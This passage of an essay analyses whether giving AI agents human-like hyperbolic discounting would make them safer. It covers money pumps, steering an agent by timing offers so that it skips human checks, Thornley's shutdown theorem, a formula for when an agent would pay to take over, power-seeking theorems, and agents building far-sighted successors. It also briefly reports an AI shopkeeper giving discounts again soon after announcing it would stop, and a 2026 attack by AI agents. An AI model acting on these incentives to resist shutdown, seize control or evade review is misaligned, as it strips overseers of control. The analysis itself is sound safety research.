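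Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed that if a designer handles this much variation by averaging everyone's discount weights, the result can have a flaw that none of the individuals has. Suppose one person discounts exponentially with γ = 0.99 per day and another with γ = 0.95, and each must choose between $100 on one day and $103 on the next. However far away those days are, the first person prefers to wait, because the $103 is worth $101.97 to them on the earlier day, while the second prefers the $100, because the $103 is worth only $97.85.

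Their average weight on tomorrow is 0.97, which makes $103 tomorrow worth $99.91, so an agent using the average takes $100 today. For payments 30 and 31 days away, the average weights are 0.4772 and 0.4681. The $100 is then worth $47.72 and the $103 is worth $48.21, so the agent plans to wait for the $103. If it uses the same average again on day 30, it will take the $100 instead.

The reversal happens because the patient person dominates the average when the payments are far off. After 30 days, the impatient person's weight has fallen to 0.21, while the patient person's is still 0.74. As the payments get closer, the impatient person regains influence. Jackson and Yariv proved that if people's discount rates differ, any method of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time unless it follows a single person or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference.

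Averaging can even produce an exact hyperbola. If everyone discounts exponentially, and discount rates across the population follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.013 per day, the average weight on a reward t days away is 1/(1 + 0.013t). The calculation is the same as Sozou's, with people's discount rates in place of hazard rates. A designer could therefore find that a hyperbola fits the pooled answers almost perfectly even though every person keeps to their plans.

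Pooling can't explain all of the hyperbolic pattern, since some of the people in the survey by Ruggeri and colleagues showed present bias within their own answers. But because of pooling, a good fit to average data is weak evidence that any one person's curve is hyperbolic. A designer can avoid the problem by fitting a curve to each person's answers and copying one of those curves, or by giving the agent a single exponential rate from the middle of the range.

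### From days to machine steps

Suppose the designer settles on k = 0.013 per day anyway, for an agent that acts once a minute. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the weight on the next step is 1/(1 + 0.013/1,440), or about 0.999991. A reward still loses half its value at a delay of 77 days, which is now about 111,000 steps.

At the human discount rate, a reward at the end of a sixteen-hour run loses less than 1% of its value. An agent with the common setting of γ = 0.99 per one-minute step would give that reward a weight of about 0.00006, and its horizon is 100 minutes by the rule of thumb from reinforcement learning. Switching to the human rate would make the agent's horizon about 1,100 times longer at the start, which is the opposite of what a designer making the change for safety would want.

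The designer could also try to copy β, but the human experiments don't establish how long "the present" lasts. *How Soon is Now?* points out that many experiments with money delay even the earliest payment slightly, to make both payments equally convenient to collect. If people overvalue only money they can have at once, these experiments won't detect that bias. The designer could set a machine's present to a minute, an hour or a day, and each choice produces a different agent. With a one-minute present and β = 0.750, the agent would give up a quarter of a reward's value to avoid waiting one minute.

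### Which clock should a fast machine use?

These conversions assume that a day is the same length for a person and a machine. A fast AI might do in an hour what takes a person several days, so a designer could argue that it should discount by work or thinking done rather than by calendar time. If the machine runs 100 times faster than a person, k becomes 1.3 per calendar day. A reward then loses half its value if it is delayed by about eighteen and a half hours, and 46% if it comes at the end of a sixteen-hour run.

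Whether to measure the horizon in calendar time or the machine's own time depends on why people discount. If they discount because rewards may disappear, calendar time is the natural choice, since most of the events that could cancel a reward don't speed up when the computer does. The same is true if they discount because the distant future is hard to foresee, although a faster machine may also foresee more. The machine's own time would be the obvious measure only if people discount because waiting is unpleasant, and a designer would then need some reason to think that waiting is unpleasant for the machine.

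Measuring delay by work done instead of calendar time also has practical problems. The agent's horizon in days would shrink whenever its developers bought faster hardware, and it's unclear how to count the work of a hundred copies running in parallel. An agent that discounts per step would also have an incentive to do more in each step, because a plan with fewer steps loses less value. Discounting by calendar time avoids these problems and matches the pace at which human overseers can notice and respond to events. But at human discount rates, the value of an outcome would barely fall over the length of a typical task.

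### Counting moves instead of days

Human planning depth would give a far shorter horizon. Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) taught volunteers a maze with six positions and two moves from each. Every move won or lost a known amount of money. The volunteers then planned sequences of two to eight moves. Eight moves gave them 256 possible sequences to compare.

People didn't search every sequence of moves. They tended to stop exploring a sequence once it involved a large loss, even when later moves would have more than made up for it. Huys and colleagues modelled this as a chance of stopping at each further move, which is higher after a large loss. A constant chance of stopping gives later moves the same weights as exponential discounting. If a planner looks eight moves ahead on average, for instance, γ is 0.875 per move, compared with 0.999991 per minute from the questionnaire.

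This habit might have some value for safety. An AI that gave up on any plan with a large early loss would overlook schemes in which it sacrifices a lot now to gain control later. It would also overlook worthwhile projects that start with a large loss, and it would still consider schemes whose early losses were small.

People don't have a fixed planning depth either. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied people playing a version of tic-tac-toe that requires four in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a model of how players search through possible moves and found that players searched deeper as they became more expert. A designer would have to choose between a beginner's depth and an expert's, and then prevent the AI from improving with practice as people do.

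What counts as a move is harder to settle. Someone who can plan only a few moves ahead in a maze may still plan a career, because "go to medical school" can be a single move in a longer plan. If an AI can treat "write the program" as one move, a limit of eight moves could let it plan months ahead. The limit produces a short horizon only if the designer also fixes the size of the moves. MONA has the same problem with step size.

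The table compares the settings a designer would get from each source, assuming constant annual rates and one-minute moves. The rows for β leave out all other discounting and assume that the present lasts less than sixteen hours.

| Source | Setting | Weight after 16 hours | Weight at 1 year | Weight at 10 years | Half of value lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human controls, Kirby's questionnaire | k = 0.013 per day | 0.991 | 0.174 | 0.021 | 77 days |
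| Matousek and colleagues, simple mean | 80% a year | 0.999 | 0.556 | 0.003 | 14 months |
| Matousek and colleagues, corrected mean | 33% a year | 0.999 | 0.752 | 0.058 | 29 months |
| Cheung and colleagues, money | β = 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.938 | never |
| Cheung and colleagues, non-monetary rewards | β = 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | never |
| Longest sequence in Huys's maze | 8 moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 minutes (cut-off) |

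Depending on the source, a "human" horizon could be as short as eight minutes or have a half-value delay of more than two years. A designer who wants a short horizon can find a human measurement to support it, but choosing that measurement, its clock and its step size would still be an engineering decision.

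## Can others exploit an agent that reverses its preferences?

If a designer gives an AI a human discount curve that restarts from the present each day, other people may be able to profit from the resulting preference reversals. The usual argument is that they could use a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off for certain. Economists use such arguments to rule out some kinds of preferences, but they have also found that money pumps work only under fairly special conditions.

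### A pump with two trades

Suppose a naive agent with k = 0.013 is due $100 on day 30. Today it values $101 on day 31 at 4.6 cents more than that $100, so it will pay a trader up to 4.6 cents to swap. On day 30, it values the $101 due the next day at 29.6 cents less than $100 in hand, so it will pay up to 29.6 cents to swap back. The agent ends up with its original $100, less up to about 34 cents in fees, and the trader never has to deliver the $101.

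The trader can do this only once with each pair of payments, because the agent's preference between them switches only once. But longer delays make each round more profitable. Suppose the agent is due $100 in a year and the trader offers $300 in two years instead. The agent will pay up to $11.19 for the swap today and, a year later, up to $47.78 to reverse it, which would leave it with about $41 of its $100.

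The trader also has to know k fairly well. The swap between $100 and $101 works only if k is between 0.010 and about 0.0143. A more patient agent keeps the $101, and the trader loses almost a dollar, while a less patient agent turns down the first trade. The swap between $100 and $300 is easier to get right, since it works for any k above about 0.0055.

For the trader to repeat the trick, the agent must also learn nothing from its losses. And there must be no rival offers. On day 30, anyone willing to lend for a day at an ordinary interest rate would pay the agent nearly $101 for its claim on tomorrow's $101. The agent would accept and finish with more than the $100 it started with.

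### What a sophisticated agent loses instead

A sophisticated agent refuses the first trade because it knows it will want the $100 back on day 30. If it made both trades, it would end up with the same $100 and have paid two fees.

The agent would still pay a few cents today to bind itself to the $101, or up to $11.19 for a binding claim to the $300. These payments aren't a money pump, because the agent gets the later reward it wanted. However, a seller with no competitors could charge almost as much as the agent is willing to pay.

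*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) lists several obstacles to commitment. A good contract must be complex enough to cover unexpected events, and an irreversible contract is risky if the agent might have made a mistake. A contract also fails if a third party can undo it. In the example above, a lender could do this by offering the agent cash in a year's time against the $300.

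### How competition protects the agent

Laibson gives a fuller example of a money pump, in which an agent consumes over three days. The agent gives each later day half the weight of the current day, but wrongly expects that on the second day it will weight the second and third days equally. The table shows how much it can consume each day, first when a single trader makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and then when traders compete.

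| | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader makes each offer just good enough for the agent to accept, and leaves the agent with less on all three days. The trader keeps almost 6% of what the agent had. With competing traders, the agent changes its mind in the same way but ends where it started, because none of them can charge more than the going price.

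Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove this more generally in *Safety in Markets*. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces its endowment, even if its preferences are inconsistent and whatever it believes about its own future behaviour. The theorem requires preferences to be time-separable, meaning that the value of consuming something on one day doesn't depend on consumption on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that people whose tastes change are in general vulnerable to a money pump, and offers a different restriction that also protects them.

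Protection from exploitation also depends on low trading costs. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make money pumps plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. This again suggests that the main weakness is naivety, not the reversal alone.

Even a sophisticated agent can be worse off in a competitive market than with no market at all. In another of Laibson's examples, the agent starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. After trading freely, it ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, so no one has taken anything from it, but its selves on all three days prefer the original allocation. The first self consumes more because it gives both later days only half weight, and the second self then takes too much of what remains.

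### Gyms and credit cards

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per expected visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit. On average, they gave up $600 in savings over their membership.

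We would expect this from people who overestimate how often they will exercise. But some members may have chosen the flat fee deliberately, because it makes each extra visit free and so encourages them to go. The data show people paying too much for what they used, which is a milder problem than a money pump, where someone would have to trade with them back and forth.

In credit markets, competition doesn't prevent this kind of loss. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models lenders who compete for borrowers with present bias. Each borrower signs with one lender, can't default, and later chooses between repayment schedules in the contract. The lenders offer cheap credit to those who repay quickly and charge large penalties for delay. Naive borrowers expect to repay quickly, then delay and pay the penalty. They also borrow too much because they underestimate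 the loan's cost.

Others can exploit an agent that makes even a small mistake in predicting its own preferences. Suppose a contract lets a borrower repay $100 next month or $150 the month after, and the borrower's dislike of paying is proportional to the amount. A borrower who expects to have β = 0.67 predicts that next month the later $150 will feel like $100.50, and so plans to pay the $100 on time. If β is actually 0.66, the $150 will feel like $99, and the borrower will delay. The error of 0.01 costs the borrower $50. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that borrowers who only slightly overestimate their self-control can suffer large losses, while those who underestimate it lose nothing.

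This is consistent with Laibson and Yariv because their consumers can trade at market prices at every stage, while a borrower in an exclusive contract has to accept the lender's penalty for delay. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that banning large penalties for postponing small repayments can improve welfare.

### Long contracts

Gottlieb and Zhang's *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2021) extended this model to any number of periods and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In each period, the contract offers a baseline option, with little consumption now and a lot later, and an alternative with more now and less later. A naive agent always expects to choose the baseline next time but takes the alternative in every period.

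In their three-period example, the agent has a total income of 1 and β = 0.5, and its utility is the square root of consumption. A firm can promise the agent 1.85 in the last period, almost twice its income, if it chooses the baseline. The firm knows the agent won't choose the baseline, and keeps 32% of the agent's income as profit.

If the agent has the bargaining power, firms can't keep that profit. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the agent then consumes as if it were time-consistent, except that it multiplies the final period's utility by an extra β. In the three-period example, it consumes 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Its long-run preferences, which leave out β, would favor an equal split, so it loses 3.8% of the utility it could have had. With the same income spread over 30 periods, it loses only 0.4%, because only the last period gets too little.

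The loss vanishes as the contract gets longer. For the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt), the average loss per period similarly falls to zero if we judge the outcome by total undiscounted utility. *Corrigendum* (Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) confirms the main theorem but points out that the model sometimes has no equilibrium. This can happen when utility has an upper limit, because the firm may then be unable to promise a future attractive enough to mislead the agent.

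The result holds only if the agent can't sign with several firms at once and firms know its present bias, β. Otherwise, the inefficiency remains however long the contract lasts. It also remains for sophisticated agents. Under a monopoly, the outcome becomes efficient, but the firm takes so much that the agent would have been better off refusing the contract. Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, in *Long-term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased*, find much the same in employment, where an employer motivates a naive worker with an attractive contract that the worker always plans to choose later.

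Work is different from consumption in Gottlieb and Zhang's model. A naive agent that must finish a task keeps postponing effort to the next period, so it applies its short-run impatience again at every step. With β = 0.75 and no other discounting, it acts as if effort ten periods away had a weight of 0.056 instead of 0.75. Long contracts don't fix this. This result may matter more for AI agents than the consumption result, since companies mostly use them to do work, but it applies only if the agent treats effort as something to avoid.

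Consistent preferences don't guarantee good contracts either. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) studies agents whose discount factor varies randomly but who make a plan for every possible value and follow it. Lenders still offer these agents worse terms for early consumption, even when the agents correctly predict how patient they will be. A contract that penalizes early consumption is therefore weak evidence that the lender is exploiting preference reversals. When agents overestimate their future patience, the contracts make them consume too late, and the inefficiency can persist over long horizons.

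### Losing without a trader

A naive agent can incur large costs without anyone trying to exploit it. Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren showed this in 2014 with a model in which a planner moves through a graph whose points are stages of a project and whose arrows are tasks with costs. At each point, the planner chooses the route with the lowest total cost, counting the next task's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by a discount factor β. It then takes one step and plans again.

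Suppose the planner has β = 0.5 and can finish a job today at a cost of 1 or postpone it for free, but the cost rises by half each day. Doing the job tomorrow seems to cost 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the planner waits, and it makes the same comparison every day. If a deadline forces it to finish after 20 days, the cost is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 times what it would have been on the first day. Each extra day multiplies the cost by 1.5, so the waste can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

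A sophisticated planner avoids nearly all of this loss. On certain days, it predicts that if it postpones the job, it will postpone again the next day. It discounts the resulting burden to 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125, which is more than the burden of acting now, so it acts. In this example, it waits one day at most. A lender could create the same problem for a naive agent by letting it defer a fee that grows by 50% each time.

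### When the agent is software

The economic research above concerns people or idealised consumers, so applying it to AI agents requires inference. Some differences would make AI agents easier to exploit. A trader who worked out how to exploit one copy of an agent could exploit every identical copy, and a million copies losing 34 cents each would together lose about $340,000. Copies that don't remember earlier sessions would also keep making the same mistake. But a developer who noticed the losses could correct every copy at once.

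If the agent uses the hyperbolic curve with k = 0.013 per day, a trader can't speed up a reversal by making more offers per second, because the agent's preferences depend on how much time has passed. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting could make exploitation much worse. Suppose the designer sets β = 0.75, treats the present as lasting one minute and adds no other discounting. An agent due $100 in one minute will pay up to $7.50 to get $110 in two minutes instead. A minute later, it will pay up to $17.50 to have the $100 immediately. A trader could therefore take a quarter of each payment within a minute.

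A trader might also read the discount function in the agent's code, or estimate it by making thousands of small test offers. Economic models differ on whether this knowledge would hurt the agent. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, find that a firm becomes more willing to create inefficiency when it knows that a consumer is naive, even under competition. But in Gottlieb and Zhang's model, the inefficiency disappears over long contracts only if firms know the agent's present bias. Publishing the discount function therefore seems riskiest when the agent makes short deals with a few powerful counterparties.

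If those counterparties are also AI systems, competition could become stronger, because rivals could examine an offer and beat it within seconds. But competition protects an agent only if the agent compares offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested AI buyers and sellers in a simulated market and found that agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Replying quickly gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. This bias towards the first offer is not direct evidence about discounting, but it would weaken the protection that Laibson and Yariv describe.

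Anthropic and the company Andon Labs observed something closer to a reversal in *Project Vend* (2025), when a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Staff talked the model into giving discounts. It announced a plan to stop, but was offering them again within days. A tendency to please customers explains this at least as well as present bias does. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because it didn't vary the delays before rewards.

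### Steering an agent by timing its offers

A developer could limit the financial losses by giving the agent a small budget. The more serious safety worry is that an outsider could use the reversals to influence what the agent does without taking any money from it.

Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.013 per day gets a reward of 93 for finishing a job immediately, or 100 if it first waits a week for a human to check its work. A month beforehand, it values the two options at 66.9 and 67.5, so it plans to wait for the check. On the day itself, the values are 93 and 91.7, so it skips the check. An outsider who wants the work to go unchecked only has to make sure the agent decides on the day. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 per day would wait in both cases, since it values the later reward at 93.2 on the day.

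Outsiders can tempt an exponential agent too, by adding a large enough immediate reward. But its choice between the same two options doesn't depend on when someone asks, so overseers can find out in advance what it will do. If they ask the hyperbolic agent a month early whether it will wait for the check, it will honestly say yes, but its preference can reverse once the earlier reward is close.

The overseers could also use timing. If they suspected that an agent was working towards a distant goal they disliked, they could offer it a smaller reward for stopping now. This would work best if they controlled which offers reached the agent, but they may not have that control if it deals with customers or other AI systems.

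One defence is to make the agent decide well before any reward arrives and then hold it to that decision. In the example above, the agent would have to choose at least 17 days before the job, which is impractical for most software. The quasi-hyperbolic agent with a one-minute present would have to choose only a little more than a minute ahead.

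## Does human-like discounting weaken the incentive to seek power?

A designer might accept an agent's preference reversals if its impatience made it much less interested in power. Theory gives some support for this, since an impatient agent will give up less now for control later. But that reasoning applies to impatience in general, and with human-like discounting, impatience fades as delays get longer.

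### What a patient agent will pay to control its off switch

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His Third Theorem shows how patience makes it harder to keep the agent from trying to influence whether the button is pressed.

The theorem assumes that a number, called utility, measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each time step. Given any two options, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). Its ranking of two options can't depend on which other options are available. It must also be indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time.

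Suppose such an agent expects utility i at one step and j at a later one. It is patient about these two steps if it would give up e at the earlier step to gain g at the later one, and would refuse an extra e at the earlier step if this cost it h at the later one:

(i − e, j + g) is better than (i, j), and (i, j) is better than (i + e, j − h).

Now suppose people may press the button before the later step. If the agent prefers (i, j) to (i, shutdown), then by transitivity it also prefers (i − e, j + g) to (i, shutdown), so it would sacrifice e to prevent the press. If it instead prefers (i, shutdown) to (i, j), then it also prefers (i, shutdown) to (i + e, j − h), so it would forgo e to make sure the press happens. If it is indifferent between (i, j) and (i, shutdown), it would do either. A more patient agent makes these trades for a smaller g or h, so it will sacrifice more for a given later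 gain or loss.

Thornley's example is an agent that tries to discover facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it also treats shutting down as equivalent to finding nothing, it will give up the 50 facts to stay on long enough to find the 101.

The human curve hardly changes this example if a step lasts a day. At k = 0.013, finding 101 facts tomorrow is worth 99.7 facts today, so the agent would give up as many as 99 facts to stay on. It would give up at most 17 if the second step came a year later, and at most two if that step came ten years later.

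Thornley considers impatience a promising approach, which designers could try by rewarding earlier results more than later ones. But he argues that any degree of impatience leaves the agent either less useful or less willing to shut down. Since every action starts a new time step, an agent that cared only about the next step would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". A more patient agent will sometimes accept a loss to control the shutdown button, so people have to make sure that tampering always causes a greater loss than the agent would accept.

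### The price of a takeover

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an agent would pay to escape human control for good. The agent earns one unit of reward per step, and at each step people shut it down with probability p. Alternatively, it can take over immediately, at a one-time cost C and the loss of that step's reward, and then run for ever. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), because later rewards count only if the agent is still running. Taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The agent therefore takes over if C is below

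C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, it would give up at most 3.74. With γ = 0.5, it would cooperate even if p were 50% and C were zero, because it would lose more by missing one step's reward than it would gain from a safer future.

Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If the agent loses nothing by fighting, people who know this will try to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. Both sides can leave each other alone if the agent would lose by fighting, so enough impatience could keep the peace even if the agent didn't share human values.

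The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the shutdown risk doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Under these assumptions, closer supervision makes the agent more dangerous. At γ = 0.99, increasing p from 1% to 10% raises the highest acceptable cost from 48.75 to about 90. In practice, people would be more likely to shut down an agent that misbehaved, which would give it some reason to cooperate.

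The model also assumes exponential discounting, and the result is much less reassuring with the hyperbolic curve that describes human discounting. Suppose each step is a day, p is 1% and k is 0.013. Cooperating is worth about 55 units, because the shutdown risk keeps the total finite. After a takeover, the agent collects one unit every day forever, which is worth an infinite amount on the hyperbolic curve. The agent would therefore give up any finite amount of reward to take over. The table shows the most it would give up, in days of reward, if it expects to run for a limited time even after a takeover.

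| Expected running time | Human curve, k = 0.013 | Exponential, same half-value delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 80 | 53 |
| Ten years | 243 | 58 |
| Unlimited | any finite cost | 58 |

A naive agent would put off some of these takeovers. If it always expects ten more years of running time, it takes over immediately only if it would lose less than about 130 days' worth of reward by doing so. If the loss is between 130 and 243 days' worth, it would plan to take over soon but postpone the attempt every day. This gives overseers some protection, but only while a takeover means losing a lot of reward.

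### How common is the incentive?

Thornley and Saklakov start with an agent that may gain from staying on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how many possible goals would give an agent a reason to stay on. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the reward for the current state and multiply the rest by (1 − γ)/γ, so that power doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

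Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 per step on average. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. The shutdown state therefore has a power of 1/2, and the state that offers the choice has a power of 2/3, whatever the value of γ.

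Impatience shrinks the reward an agent gains from being in the higher-power state, though it doesn't change which of these states has more power. Without the rescaling, the power gap of 1/6 corresponds to 16.5 units of reward at γ = 0.99 and about 0.17 at γ = 0.5. An impatient agent may still prefer to keep its options open, but it will give up much less to do so.

The general theorem also holds at every γ. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" means that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the first state as favour the second.

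Total myopia can remove the tendency to move towards more options. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent is at a junction with more options to the right than to the left. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward, so if rewards are assigned randomly, it is equally likely to go either way. They also find that agents maximising average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1, tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

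Between these extremes, a lower γ may change the kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that more short-sighted agents may tend to accumulate short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. The theory probably still applies to agents that discount hyperbolically. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results from optimal agents to any whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes, and an agent that ranks its plans by hyperbolically weighted rewards seems to fit that description.

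Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems like those of Turner and colleagues give little reason to expect a catastrophe. Power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's own goals, which could include saving the whales. Avoiding shutdown is also very different from wanting to disempower humanity.

His second objection uses an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent would do something like count sheep. If designers replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, the theorem would imply that agents tend to go there. So either this trick solves the power-seeking problem, or counting options is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

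Thorstad also objects that the behaviour most reassigned reward functions favour tells us little about an agent that has learned its values through training. Someone who helps an old lady across the road, for example, isn't merely lucky to lack a robber's values. This seems the most damaging objection, because developers don't choose goals at random, but it doesn't show that training will give an agent the goals its developers intended.

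If Thorstad is right, a designer who makes an agent impatient may be making it less useful to suppress an incentive that few trained agents would have. His critique doesn't affect Thornley's theorem, which takes the agent's preferences as given, or Saklakov's cost formula. It does undermine Saklakov's claim that takeover is attractive under almost all reward functions. That claim also goes beyond what Turner and colleagues proved. If rewards are random, the shutdown state sometimes has the highest reward, and the agent is then better off shutting down.

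### When patience prolongs a scheme

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a less formal argument for myopic preferences. A far-sighted agent has more time to gain and use power. It can also justify temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until people deploy it. He expects far-sighted agents to be more likely to hold on to power, whereas a myopic agent may give up power it no longer needs.

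Economic theory partly supports this. Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, study when agents stop an activity that brings uncertain gains and losses. They call one agent more patient than another if the ratio of its discount weight to the other's never falls as the delay grows. They prove that the more patient agent continues at least as long, provided that agents can stop at any time and stopping never brings a loss. For example, the more patient agent may accept early losses for the sake of later gains when a less patient one would quit.

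The result also holds for naive agents, and for sophisticated agents with hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An agent with k = 0.013 should therefore abandon a costly scheme no later than one with k = 0.001. The economists don't discuss AI, but many schemes for gaining power would also have early costs and late benefits.

If the cost of stopping grows over time, the result can reverse. Quah and Strulovici recall Amartya Sen's example of a polluter, in which the more patient agent may stop polluting earlier. Suppose the clean-up costs 100 today and 1% more each day. At k = 0.013, paying 101 tomorrow feels like paying 99.7 today, so a naive agent postpones the clean-up every day. At k = 0.001, it feels like paying 100.9 today, so the agent cleans up today. Impatience could therefore prolong harmful activities that become more expensive to undo.

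A patient agent may also finish sooner if it can control the pace. In another of their examples, an agent passes through an unrewarding stage before a lucrative one. A patient agent may accept a small loss to get through the first stage faster, so it finishes the whole activity earlier. A patient AI might likewise accept large losses to make a quick bid for power that an impatient one would never start.

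### The threshold under the human curve

An agent with the human curve will pay a cost c now for a prize R that arrives after T days only if R/(1 + kT) is greater than c, so the ratio of prize to cost must satisfy

R/c > 1 + kT.

For an exponential agent with the same half-value delay of 77 days, the ratio must exceed 2^(T/77). The table gives both thresholds.

| Delay before the prize | Human curve, k = 0.013 | Exponential, same half-value delay |
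|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 30 days | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| 77 days | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 5.7 | 27 |
| 2 years | 10.5 | 720 |
| 10 years | 48 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |

For delays under 77 days, the human curve discourages schemes slightly more than the exponential does. Neither agent is more patient overall in Quah and Strulovici's sense. The hyperbolic agent is less patient when choosing between dates in the first 34 days and more patient when choosing between later dates.

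A threshold of 48 would rule out many ten-year schemes. But the threshold grows only in proportion to the delay, so doubling the delay to twenty years raises it to about 96. A prize that grew even moderately with time could outpace it. If the designer also copied people's tendency to discount large sums less, both k and the threshold would be lower for the largest prizes.

The protection is even weaker if the reward from seizing power lasts. Suppose seizing power would bring one extra unit of reward every day from year ten to year 100. At k = 0.013, the hyperbolic agent would value this at about 176 units today, while the exponential agent would value it at less than a trillionth of a unit. If the extra reward never ended, the hyperbolic agent would again accept any finite loss to get it. An agent that gained control over resources, or over its own off switch, might expect to keep it.

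A designer could respond by capping the agent's reward, say at 1 unit per day. If honest work earned 0.9, taking over could add at most 0.1 per day. The cap would limit the value of a single large prize, but small gains would still add up. An extra 0.1 per day from year ten to year 100 is worth almost 18 units today, and if the gain never ended, its value today would be infinite.

Squaring the denominator weakens the incentive more, because a permanent gain of one unit per day starting in ten years is then worth only about 1.6 units today. However, it also cuts the weight on a reward a year away from 17% to 3%, so the agent no longer discounts as the human data suggest. If the designer set an end date instead, much of the protection against the pursuit of lasting gains would come from the date itself, which the designer would have to choose without help from the human data.

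### Quick plans and late penalties

Some harmful plans would bring their reward too soon for human discounting to matter. A reward that arrives in three days needs to be only 4% larger than what the AI gives up to get it. In July 2026, an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face lasted about three days. Carlsmith warns that a very capable system may be able to do a lot of harm even in a short time, and that the length of time that counts as safe will change as systems become able to do more in a given period. He also mentions that an AI might stop and restart the internal clock that its discounting depends on.

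Supporters of human discounting can reply that it only has to deter slow schemes, because monitoring and access controls can handle fast ones. This is reasonable if the defences are independent. But an agent that can't gain from a slow scheme still has a reason to look for a faster one, so developers would have to expect more attempts to get past monitoring and access controls.

A short-sighted agent also cares less about delayed harm and punishment. Suppose it gains 1 unit by breaking a rule today, and an audit has a 50% chance of catching it. An immediate penalty must exceed 2 units to deter it. A penalty that comes a year later must exceed 11.5 units to deter an agent with the human curve, and about 54 to deter the exponential agent. A smaller penalty is enough with the human curve because it gives more weight to distant events. For the same reason, the human curve is worse at discouraging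 schemes with distant prizes.

Overseers can partly solve this by auditing sooner. If the penalty comes within three days, about 2.1 units is enough at k = 0.013. But they can't do the same for harms that take years to appear, such as a security flaw that nobody notices or damage to a company's reputation. The agent would give a loss ten years away only 2% of its full weight, so a designer who wanted it to take more care would have to use a lower discount rate for losses than for gains.

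A steep discount can also make an agent more willing to take risks. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per day and can gain 5 units today by doing something that carries a 10% risk of permanent shutdown. With γ = 0.99 per day, its future is worth 99 units, so the expected loss is 9.9 units and it refuses. With γ = 0.9, its future is worth 9 units, so the expected loss is 0.9 units and it accepts. An agent with the human curve and a year of work ahead would refuse, because its future is worth about 134 units.

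Impatience therefore has two opposite effects on the safety of an agent with an off switch. An agent that values its future has more to lose from shutdown. This makes it more likely to follow rules if overseers will shut it down for breaking them, but it also gives the agent more to gain by disabling the switch. Some patience may make the agent safer if the switch is secure, but patience adds to the danger if the agent can get around it.

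### Successors and broken promises

A short-sighted agent that doesn't seek power itself might also build a far-sighted one that does. For example, it could earn a fee this week by writing an investment program that plans decades ahead. The agent would give the fee almost full weight, but any harm the program does in ten years a weight of only 2%.

Developers could require human approval before an agent creates another agent. But people may themselves ask for a far-sighted system. Carlsmith expects demand for AI that can run factories, companies and scientific experiments, all of which involve long-term goals. People could divide this work among myopic systems, with some proposing long-term plans and humans deciding whether to follow them, but Carlsmith thinks competition would push companies to automate more of the process.

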